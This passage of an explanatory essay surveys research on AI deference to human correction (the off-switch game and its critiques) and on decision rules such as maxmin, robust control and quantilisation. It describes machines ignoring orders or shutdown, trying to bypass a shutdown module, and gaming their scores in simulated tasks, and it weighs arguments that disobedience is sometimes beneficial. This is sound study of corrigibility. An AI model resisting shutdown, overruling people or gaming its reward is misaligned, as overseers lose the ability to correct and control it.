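When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it thinks it is itself. More generally, if the act is good with probability $p$, gains $G$ if good and loses $L$ if bad, the machine defers when

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \;<\; \frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,G}$$

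A machine that assigns a 99 per cent chance to gaining 2 and a 1 per cent chance to losing 200 will defer to anyone whose judgement is slightly better than a coin toss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error, and deference in its model also depends on the machine's confidence in its own decision and in the person's.

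But $p$ and $L$ are the machine's own estimates. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that each of many acts is good, but only 60 per cent of them are, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 1.96 and deferring 1.88, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 0.4 and deferring 1.1. The machine would have deferred if it had known that it had only a 60 per cent chance of being right. A confident but mistaken optimiser therefore stops deferring in the cases where people could correct its worst errors.

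The optimiser's curse makes such overconfidence likely. Suppose a machine compares ten plans whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, using estimates with a noise variance of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.18. If the machine uses that estimate uncorrected, it stops deferring once the person's error rate passes 0.24 per cent. If it properly shrinks the estimate towards the mean, it keeps deferring up to 1.7 per cent. Someone who is wrong once in 100 decisions can therefore stop the machine only if it makes this correction.

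Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty was accurate. Exaggerating that uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but reduced the value produced, particularly when the machine had many possible acts, because it still had to work out which one to propose.

A machine also defers only when asking gains more expected value than it loses. One that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.02 by deferring to a perfect judge, so it will act without asking if interrupting her loses more than that.

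People may be more careful when more is at stake, which would help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who allows the act with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is (and $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms). With $\beta = 1$, she errs 12 per cent of the time when the act is worth +2 or −2, but only 0.7 per cent of the time when it is worth +5 or −5. A machine that is 99 per cent sure would overrule her in the small case and defer in the large one. This is reassuring for familiar choices, but people could also be worse at judging plans that are large, new and complicated.

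### Learning values from what people do

The game starts with the machine holding a belief about $U$. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which it learns that belief. In their example, a person is given several pairs of risottos that differ only in the amount of butter, and she tells the machine which one she prefers in each pair. The machine works out which value functions fit her answers and how much doubt remains, then decides whether to make a new recipe, stick with her usual one or let her choose.

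Even consistent answers of this kind reveal only the order of her preferences, not how much more she values one option than another, and those differences determined the choice in the umbrella example.

Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person is boundedly rational: she does her best within limits and makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. They prove that a machine that is certain about her values will never defer to such a person. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, but it isn't sufficient, because her errors may still outweigh the machine's uncertainty.

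They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. When it kept only the single value function that fitted best, it never deferred. Three methods that also kept track of the remaining uncertainty led to broadly similar decisions, even though some were much cruder than others. So a machine doesn't need perfect Bayesian calculations to have a reason to defer, but it does need some representation of its own doubt. (The simulations assume that the machine starts with the right prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.)

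*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a long series of orders. The machine assumes that the person sometimes gives bad orders, infers what she values from all of them together, and then does what it calculates is best for her. If its model is right, it does at least as well on average as a machine that obeys every order, and better if she is imperfect. But it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

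A machine with the wrong model also becomes disobedient. In the earlier example of two road projects, one saves slightly more time but causes crashes. A person who cares about crashes orders the machine to build the other. If the machine's model covers only travel time, that order makes sense only under a value function that counts saved time as bad. The machine therefore treats the order as a mistake and builds the dangerous road.

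In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines whose models left out features that people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than if they had just obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary at first, but still learned the right values in the end. It is therefore safer to include too many features in a machine's model than too few.

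The method of learning matters too. Suppose the machine overestimates people's error-proneness by a factor of two. If it picks the value function that makes their orders most probable, all its estimates double and its ranking of acts stays the same. If it uses the posterior mean, the ranking can change, because it gives the orders less weight relative to its prior. The posterior mean is the best choice when the whole model is right, but the cruder method is less sensitive to this mistake.

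Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The machine obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and counts how many of the orders, each taken alone, make sense under its model. If too many do not, the model is probably missing a feature, and the machine should keep obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

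### Errors the machine does not suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) replied that the trial period can't detect every error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose a machine can't distinguish a good act from a bad one, so it records both under the same name and always performs the bad one. During the trial, the person orders the act with that name every time, as the machine predicted, so the machine passes the test, takes over, and performs the bad act from then on.

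Carey's main example is a sign error. The machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. It correctly treats the two kinds of preference as equally likely. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so that the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

A machine with this fault takes the risky act whatever the person orders, because it calculates the value as 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In 5 per cent of cases the person loses 50 units, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the machine. A shutdown option doesn't help, because the machine ignores the instruction.

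This machine is uncertain about the person's preferences but not about the sign, where the error lies. To be sure that the machine defers, designers would have to make it uncertain about everything they might have got wrong. This is the realisability problem again, and it is particularly awkward here because an off switch is supposed to work when the designers have made a mistake.

### When the signal may be wrong

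The philosopher Sven Neth raises two further objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The more basic one is that some machines may not value learning. A decision-maker that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. A decision-maker whose probabilities are ranges rather than single numbers may also refuse it. An expected-value maximiser with precise probabilities has neither problem, but it can still refuse evidence if it isn't certain that it will update correctly. Neth thinks real machines should have this doubt, since exact updating is too hard to compute in general and any physical system can malfunction.

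The other objection is that a machine that values learning may still fail to learn the person's true preferences. Suppose an assistant program is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking right away is worth 40 on average, while asking her first and booking only if she agrees is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But her answer might be the opposite of what she really prefers, because the program misheard her or she is deceiving herself. If the chance of this exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the program books without asking.

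The program is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. If the stakes were equal, it would stop deferring to her once she chose wrongly more than 10 per cent of the time. But she gains 45 on average if she would like the hotel and loses only 5 on average if she wouldn't, so the program stops deferring at 1.2 per cent.

This also shows that deferring is different from learning. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer is 2 per cent. Good's theorem still applies, so the program loses nothing by listening to Alice before it decides. But if she says no, it books the hotel anyway, so her answer does not work as an off switch. After her "no", there is an 84 per cent chance that she would dislike the hotel, but the expected value of booking is still about 2.8.

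A referee objected that a machine shouldn't always defer if the answers it hears may be wrong. Neth agrees that ignoring them can be reasonable if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the proposal was meant to make a machine safe without designers having to specify the right value function in advance. If its safety depends on the right prior over value functions, choosing that prior is probably just as hard.

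### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

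| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she says no, and 2 with version 2.0, so she says yes. This gives an expected value of 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she knows that a question means modern code and allows it only on version 2.0. The expected value rises to 1.75. Even though the person and the machine have the same goal and neither makes errors, under the best plan the machine acts without asking her half the time.

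If the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that telling her more can make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always defers when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it defers only half the time, and the expected value rises from 1 to 1.33.

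Letting the machine communicate more can also make it defer less. If it can send only a few different messages, adding one more can change it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. This is because the extra message makes a better joint plan possible, and that plan may involve the machine acting alone. But if the machine can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer.

The person benefits in all these cases, so the machine is right not to ask if the numbers in the table capture everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues worry that the numbers often won't. Someone watching the machine bypass her would also find it hard to tell whether it had useful private information or a faulty value function. It isn't clear how common such situations are, since Garber and colleagues constructed these examples to disprove general claims.

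The person may also have several value functions with no common scale, such as one for travel time and one for forests. Benavoli and colleagues consider a machine that rejects an option only if another is better by every value function. If the person makes no errors, this machine never has grounds to reject deferring, but it may not have grounds to prefer deferring either. They expect several value functions to be harder to learn and to lead to more deference, but they have not tested this.

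### Is imperfect deference good enough?

Supporters of the proposal don't want unconditional obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues think that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until the machines' models are much better.

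This is a fair answer to the charge that machines will sometimes disobey, but it gives up the guarantee that they will defer. Neth argues that a guarantee is needed because a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a machine that stops climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange. He also argues that strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, make it possible to prove that machines will defer but may not hold for real machines, while weaker assumptions hold more widely but prove little. Neth acknowledges that it isn't obvious that present AI systems follow a rule such as maximising expected value.

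A machine has a reason to accept correction if its doubts about its value function are accurate, the people correcting it understand their own values better than it does, and asking them has little downside. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise makes deference depend on the machine's uncertainty being calibrated and on people intervening rationally enough. *Human Control* (2023) notes that an inaccurate prior can stop people's instructions from correcting important errors.

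Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the condition that the machine has no better source of information. Suppose the machine that is 60 per cent sure of its act could study records of the person's past choices. The records indicate whether the act is good with a 5 per cent error rate, while she errs 10 per cent of the time. Deferring is worth 1.0 and relying on the records is worth 1.1. If the records indicate that the act is good, the machine becomes 97 per cent sure and no longer has a reason to ask her. The reason to defer therefore weakens as the machine learns, even if its early doubts were accurate.

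Carey concludes that people need a switch that works without the machine's agreement. Suppose the machine in his example has a small, separate module that always obeys a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe act and shut the machine down if it does something else. She gains 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9. This works only if the machine can't bypass the module, because a faulty machine will try to.

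One response is to give the machine a reward for shutting down equal to the value it expects from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the machine keeps the switch if avoiding it would lose a little value, but avoids it if it could gain even a little by doing so, perhaps by using the parts for something else. If the reward is too large, the machine shuts itself down when it should be working.

Other proposals change the machine's preferences instead of its uncertainty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested a machine with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such a machine wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the shutdown instruction a separate part of every act, and requires that when the person wants a shutdown, blocking it is always a worse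 choice for the machine. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. If obeying a shutdown order had that kind of priority, the machine would no longer rank its options by a single expected value, and no estimated benefit could be large enough to make it disobey.

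## Decision rules that rely less on a single estimate

Giving a shutdown order absolute priority stops an optimiser from using estimated benefits to decide whether to shut down. Other proposals change how it uses its estimates in every decision. These proposals are easiest to compare on a single example.

Suppose a transport authority can build a network of road tunnels (the bold plan), improve junctions and bus lanes (the moderate plan) or do nothing. It has three models of future traffic and doesn't know which is right.

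| | Traffic grows | Traffic stays level | Traffic falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 10 | 4 | −12 |
| Moderate plan | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the authority gives the models weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bold plan has an expected value of 3.8 and the moderate plan 3.1, so an expected-value maximiser chooses the bold plan. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the figures are 1.6 and 2.8, and it chooses the moderate plan. If the middle weight stays at 0.3, it switches to the moderate plan when the weight on falling traffic rises above 0.237. Few forecasters could justify a weight of 0.2 over one of 0.3.

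### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that these people are often reasonable and that a simple rule describes their choices. The rule scores each option by a weighted average of its expected value on the best available estimate and its lowest expected value on any probabilities that the evidence leaves open. The less someone trusts the estimate, the more weight the lowest value gets. Suppose the authority's best estimate of the probabilities is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but it can't rule out any others. Under this rule, it builds the tunnels only if the expected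 value on that estimate gets more than about 95 per cent of the weight.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, studied a rule that uses only the lowest value. The decision-maker has a set $C$ of probability distributions and chooses the option $A$ with the highest

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[V(A)]$$

For the urn, let $C$ contain every possible mixture. A bet on red has a one in three chance of winning, while a bet on black could have no chance. A bet on "black or yellow" always has a two in three chance, but a bet on "red or yellow" could have as little as one in three. Maxmin therefore produces both common preferences.

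Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, much as Savage derived expected value. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, but require Independence only when the option mixed in is one whose result is certain. They add uncertainty aversion, the axiom that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In the urn example, someone might be indifferent between betting on black and on yellow. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, she has a one in three chance of winning however many balls are black, so the toss removes the ambiguity.

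If the authority allows any weights on the three models, the bold plan's worst case is −12, the moderate plan's is 1 and doing nothing's is 0. The authority therefore chooses the moderate plan and gets at least 1 whichever model is right. But if traffic grows, it gets 4 instead of 10, so it gives up 6 units for the guarantee. With a smaller set of weightings, it gives up less. Suppose $C$ contains only the two weightings at the start of the example and everything between them. The bold plan's worst case is then 1.6 and the moderate plan's is 2.8. The authority still chooses the moderate plan, but it gives up only 0.7 units on average if the first weighting was correct.

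People may be less averse to ambiguity than Ellsberg's example suggests. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, looked for the odds at which people become indifferent between known and unknown chances, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. That weakens maxmin as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't settle which rule an authority should use.

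### Regret

An authority that looks only at worst cases ignores the gains it could miss. Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, takes those gains into account. A plan's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best plan under that model. The authority chooses the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

| | Traffic grows | Traffic stays level | Traffic falls | Largest regret |
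|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Moderate plan | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The authority again chooses the moderate plan, which is never more than 6 units worse than the best plan. The gap reaches 6 if traffic grows.

The two rules would disagree if the loss on the tunnels were smaller. If the bold plan lost 4 units in falling traffic instead of 12, its largest regret would be 5, so minimax regret would favour it. Maxmin would still favour the moderate plan, because its worst outcome is a gain of 1, while the bold plan's is a loss of 4.

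An awkward feature of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the bold plan still loses 4 if traffic falls, and the authority also considers turning roads into parks, which is worth 5 if traffic falls and −10 otherwise. The parks scheme's largest regret is 20, so the authority rejects it. But the scheme raises the best possible result if traffic falls from 1 to 5. This raises the bold plan's largest regret to 9, so the authority switches from the bold plan to the moderate one.

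The authority can also reduce its largest regret by choosing at random, though few elected officials would want to explain choosing between tunnels and bus lanes by lottery. In the original example, choosing the bold plan with probability 6/19 and the moderate plan with probability 13/19 lowers the largest average regret from 6 to 4.1.

### Small departures from one model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a more gradual method, robust control, which engineers use to keep a machine stable when their model of it is slightly wrong. The decision-maker starts with a benchmark distribution $P$ and imagines an opponent who can replace it with a worse distribution $Q$. The opponent has to pay for the change, and the price rises with the distance between the two. Each option gets the value

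$$\min_Q \Big\{ E_Q[V(A)] + \theta\, D(Q\,\|\,P) \Big\} \;=\; -\theta \log E_P\big[e^{-V(A)/\theta}\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\theta$ sets the price. If $\theta$ is very large, the opponent leaves the benchmark alone and the rule becomes ordinary expected-value maximisation. If $\theta$ is close to zero, the opponent can choose any weights on the three models almost free of charge, and the rule becomes maxmin.

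With the benchmark at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two plans have these values:

| Price of departures, $\theta$ | Bold plan | Moderate plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.44 | 3.09 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| 10 | −0.48 | 3.03 |

At a penalty of 50, the opponent's best move against the bold plan raises the weight on falling traffic from 20 to 27 per cent, just enough to change the authority's choice. At a penalty of 10, the weight rises to 63 per cent.

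The formula implies that, under any distribution $Q$, an option's expected value is at least its robust value minus $\theta D(Q\,\|\,P)$. If the error in the benchmark $P$ is small, expected value can therefore be only slightly below the robust value. If the benchmark is correct, the authority gives up 0.7 units on average by choosing the moderate plan.

*Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) connects this method to Gilboa and Schmeidler's by treating the opponent's possible distributions as the set $C$. That partially answers the most common objection to maxmin, that the set is arbitrary. Adding a fourth model in which the moderate plan loses 20 units can make a maxmin authority do nothing, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't determine whether that model belongs in the set. Their theorem identifies the set from a person's preferences, so a set that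 doesn't fit the evidence can still satisfy their axioms, just as Savage's single prior can satisfy his without fitting the evidence.

In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent propose using past data to decide how much misspecification to worry about. A decision-maker should take seriously any distribution that her records can't easily distinguish from the benchmark. Suppose the authority has records showing whether traffic grew, stayed level or fell in earlier cities. With 20 cities, a test between the benchmark weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the pessimistic weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives the wrong answer nearly 30 per cent of the time. With 100 cities it is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and with 500 well under 1 per cent. An authority with 20 cities should therefore take the pessimistic weights seriously, while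 one with 500 can dismiss them if the benchmark fits the records better.

Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* likewise uses such error rates to limit how much robustness is plausible. This is much better than picking $\theta$ by taste, but it depends on the past cities resembling the present one. If people start working from home next year, 500 older records could lead the authority to dismiss the model it needs.

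### When caution rules out every new policy

Suppose the moderate plan would lose 1 unit if traffic fell, instead of gaining 1. Its worst case is now below zero, so a maxmin authority that allows all weights does nothing, even though the plan would gain 4 units if traffic grew and 3 if it stayed level. The authority would reject any plan with a possible loss, however small.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a stronger result about evidence. In their main example, a government is considering a new policy and has estimates of its effect in other countries. The effect at home may differ from the effect in a similar country by no more than some limit. If the similar country gained 3 units and the limit is 5, the effect at home is between −2 and 8. More data from abroad would make the estimate of 3 more precise,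 but couldn't show whether the policy works at home.

They find that the maxmin rule keeps the old policy whatever the data show. Before the data arrive, the government compares complete rules for responding to them. Any rule that sometimes adopts the new policy could adopt a harmful one after a misleadingly good result, so its worst-case average is below zero. A rule that never adopts the new policy has a worst case of zero, so maxmin selects it, and the government never uses the evidence it paid for.

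Minimax regret handles the same problem better. Suppose the government is sure that the effect lies between −2 and 8, and can give the policy to a randomly chosen share of the population. Its largest regret is 2 if it gives the policy to everyone, 8 if it gives it to no one, and 1.6 if it gives it to 80 per cent of people. But Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and they can recommend different policies for the same data. All of these rules randomise for at least some data. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore single out the rule that randomises least often, which in their example randomises only when the estimated range includes both gains and losses.

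A maxmin authority can also avoid paralysis by narrowing the set of weightings it considers. If it is confident that the weights lie between the two original weightings, the moderate plan that might lose 1 unit is worth at least 2.2 on average, which is better than doing nothing.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines maxmin with a stricter standard, on which one option is objectively better than another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. Even if the authority allows all weights, the original moderate plan is objectively better than doing nothing, because it gains under every model. Neither the bold plan nor the moderate plan is objectively better than the other, so the authority needs another rule to choose between them. Maxmin can be that rule because it can rank any two options. People who dispute the choice can still agree on which comparisons hold under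 every distribution.

### Plans that change when news arrives

A maxmin decision-maker can make a plan and then want to abandon it, even though she has learned nothing unexpected. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and will announce only whether it is yellow. Before the announcement, she prefers the bet on "black or yellow", which has a two in three chance of winning, to the bet on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one in three.

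If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, only red and black remain, and she updates each distribution in her set. The chance of red is now at least one in three, while the chance of black could be zero, so she wants to swap her bet for "red or yellow". The announcement therefore never gives her a reason to prefer "black or yellow", and sometimes she will pay to swap it. By her own standard, she would do better not to hear the announcement. Bradley and Steele found that free evidence can be bad for people whose probabilities are ranges, and their finding covers cases of this kind.

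She could commit to her first choice, for example by signing a contract that forbids the swap. This works if she trusts her original judgement more than her later one and has some way to bind herself.

Alternatively, she could work backwards. Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors construct recursive versions of maxmin and robust control, which assess later decisions first and use the results to assess earlier ones. If she applies the worst case at each step, she values "black or yellow" at 0, because she fears both that the ball won't be yellow and that, if it isn't, it can't be black. She values "red or yellow" at one third, so she chooses it from the start and never wants to swap. Her choices are now consistent, but she has turned down a bet with a known two in three chance of winning. No mixture of balls could produce the combination she fears, since an urn with no yellow balls must have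 60 black ones.

Hansen and Sargent have argued that this kind of inconsistency causes little trouble in economic applications. It may not arise for a single optimiser that makes one irreversible choice. It is more serious for an authority that reviews a programme every year, because other people can predict when the authority will change its mind and can profit from the change.

### Good enough instead of best

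Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that passes some threshold. A satisficer who doesn't look for the highest estimate is less exposed to the optimiser's curse. With ten equally good options, the estimate for a random pick from those with above-average estimates is too high by 0.80 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.54 for the highest estimate.

But a threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option to choose. If the transport authority requires an expected value of at least 3 and uses the first set of weights, both the bold and moderate plans pass. A satisficer may also reach its threshold by an extreme method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) mentions the objection that a satisficing machine might build an expected-value maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

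Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation as a more precise version of the idea. The machine needs a trusted distribution over actions, such as a record of how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and draws an action at random from that fraction. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

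For the transport authority, suppose 5 per cent of comparable authorities built tunnels, 35 per cent chose something like the moderate plan and 60 per cent did nothing. With the first set of weights and $q$ at 20 per cent, the quantiliser keeps all 5 percentage points for the tunnels and 15 of the 35 for the moderate plan. It chooses the tunnels with probability 5/20, or 25 per cent, and the moderate plan otherwise.

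The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let $P(a)$ be the trusted distribution's probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's probability, and $c(a)$ the harm from that action that the value estimate leaves out, which is never negative. The quantiliser discards some actions and scales up the rest by at most $1/q$, so $Q(a) \leq P(a)/q$ for every action. Multiplying by the harm and adding up gives

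$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

A 10 per cent quantiliser therefore does at most ten times as much hidden harm, on average, as actions drawn from the trusted distribution would. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A maximiser has no such limit, because it can put all its probability on an action that people almost never take.

Suppose the trusted distribution gives each of 100 actions a 1 per cent chance. For 99 of them, the estimated values are correct and range from 1 to 99. The last action has an estimated value of 100, but it does no good and causes 1,000 units of harm.

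| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average estimate | Average benefit | Average harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the maximiser) | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 10% | 95.5 | 85.5 | 100 | −14.5 |
| 20% | 90.5 | 85.5 | 50 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 73.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| 100% | 50.5 | 49.5 | 10 | 39.5 |

The maximiser always picks the disaster and loses 1,000, while the 10 per cent quantiliser loses 100 to it on average. In this case, though, a random draw from the trusted distribution would do better than either. The best setting keeps just under half the actions, but the designer couldn't find it without knowing how large the disaster's loss is. Someone who looked only at the average estimate would think every cut in $q$ had helped. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

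### Where quantilisation fails

The guarantee is weak if the trusted distribution is itself harmful on average. If five of the 100 actions were overrated disasters, the average harm would be 50 for a random draw and 500 for the 10 per cent quantiliser. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average harm. A record of human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but it includes fraud and recklessness, and actions that are harmless when people take them occasionally may be harmful when a machine takes them constantly.

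A trusted distribution can also look safe because hidden benefits offset hidden harms. Suppose the 50 actions with the lowest estimates each do 1,000 units of good that the estimates leave out, and the 50 with the highest each do 1,000 units of hidden harm. A random draw from all 100 does no net hidden harm on average, but every action in the top half is harmful in this way. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilisation has the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. Without a limit on hidden benefits or harms, quantilisation has no guarantee, and only copying the trusted distribution has one.

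Repetition weakens the guarantee too. A 10 per cent quantiliser that chooses independently from the 100 actions ten times has a 65 per cent chance of causing the disaster at least once, compared with 10 per cent for random draws from the trusted distribution. The problem is worse when a disaster takes several steps. If it requires five wrong steps in a row, and each has a 1 per cent chance under the trusted distribution, someone who follows that distribution has a one in 10 billion chance of causing it. A machine that quantilises at each step could raise that chance to one in 100,000, which is a 100,000-fold increase, although the increase at each step is only tenfold.

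The machine could instead quantilise once over complete five-step plans, which brings the factor back to ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions in simple simulated worlds, assuming a particular relationship between the harms of separate steps. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. The designer still needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, though, and people have tried far fewer plans than individual actions.

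Carey also tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks, using records of people playing them. In each task, the machine's score left out part of what the designer wanted:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to escape a valley, and the machine earned points for being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, and the machine earned points for leaning forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
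- In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. But only the strictest quantiliser in Hopper did substantially better than a machine that copied the human players, and in the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than that machine. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. Carey points out that the quantilisers were only approximate, because they learned from a limited sample of play. The experiments are small, with five runs for each quantiliser, but they suggest that most of the safety came from copying people and little from the extra optimisation.

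Researchers also disagree about whether a quantiliser would remain a quantiliser. MIRI suggests that it would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the trusted distribution makes that step very unusual. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for it to keep the same method when it improves itself or builds other machines.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they reduce performance everywhere, including where the value function is fine. The early-stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested has a similar drawback. The plan considers it more promising to limit how far ahead a machine optimises. It cites Farquhar and colleagues, who trained language-model agents on short-term results, using a person's approval to account for longer-term effects, and so avoided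 forms of cheating that take several steps. This training relies on the person recognising a good step.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Investment provides some of the best evidence on whether rules that ignore estimates can beat rules that maximise them. In the standard method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. The alternative is to split the money equally among $N$ assets, which requires no estimates.

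DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal shares with 14 versions of the optimised portfolio on seven sets of market data. Many versions included corrections for estimation error. They tested the portfolios on returns from after the period used for the estimates. No version was consistently better than equal shares on any of three measures. One measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above a safe asset's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

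With 25 assets, the optimiser needs estimates of 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. If an asset's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, ten years of data give its average monthly return with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, or about 5.5 points a year. This error is larger than most real differences between assets' average returns, so the optimiser gives more weight to assets that happened to do well. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with figures typical of US shares, the optimised portfolio would need around 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and 6,000 months with 50.

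Later researchers have claimed to beat equal shares. Some drop the estimated average returns, which cause the most damage, and minimise risk alone. Others, including Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou in 2011, shrink an optimised portfolio towards equal shares by mixing the two. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li collected 13 rules said to beat equal shares and pointed out that a comparison on a handful of datasets can favour one side by chance. The best-looking rule can therefore be overrated through the same selection effect that inflates the estimate for the best-looking asset. The remedy is to test every rule on many datasets.

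Naive optimisation failed even in a field with decades of clean numerical data, which is strong evidence against it. But equal shares do well partly because the investor divides the money among assets that are all reasonable to own. Equal shares would not work for a transport budget, because splitting it among 461 proposals would leave every road unfinished.

### Learning from records that can't grow

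Some optimisers have to learn from a fixed set of records. For instance, a program might learn how to treat patients from old hospital files. If it maximises estimated value, it will tend to choose treatments that few patients received, because those have the least reliable estimates. It can't try those treatments and correct its mistakes before it is put into use.

Pessimistic methods score each option at the lower end of its plausible range. Suppose every estimate is within $w$ of the true value, where $w$ is larger for options with less data. The program chooses the option with the highest $\hat{\mu} - w$. If $A^*$ is its choice and $B$ is the truly best option, then

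$$\mu_{A^*} \;\geq\; \hat{\mu}_{A^*} - w_{A^*} \;\geq\; \hat{\mu}_B - w_B \;\geq\; \mu_B - 2w_B$$

so it loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best option. A plain maximiser can lose up to $w_{A^*} + w_B$, which includes the uncertainty about whatever it chose. If the best treatment has a $w$ of 0.2 and a rare one has a $w$ of 4, the pessimist loses at most 0.4 and the maximiser up to 4.2.

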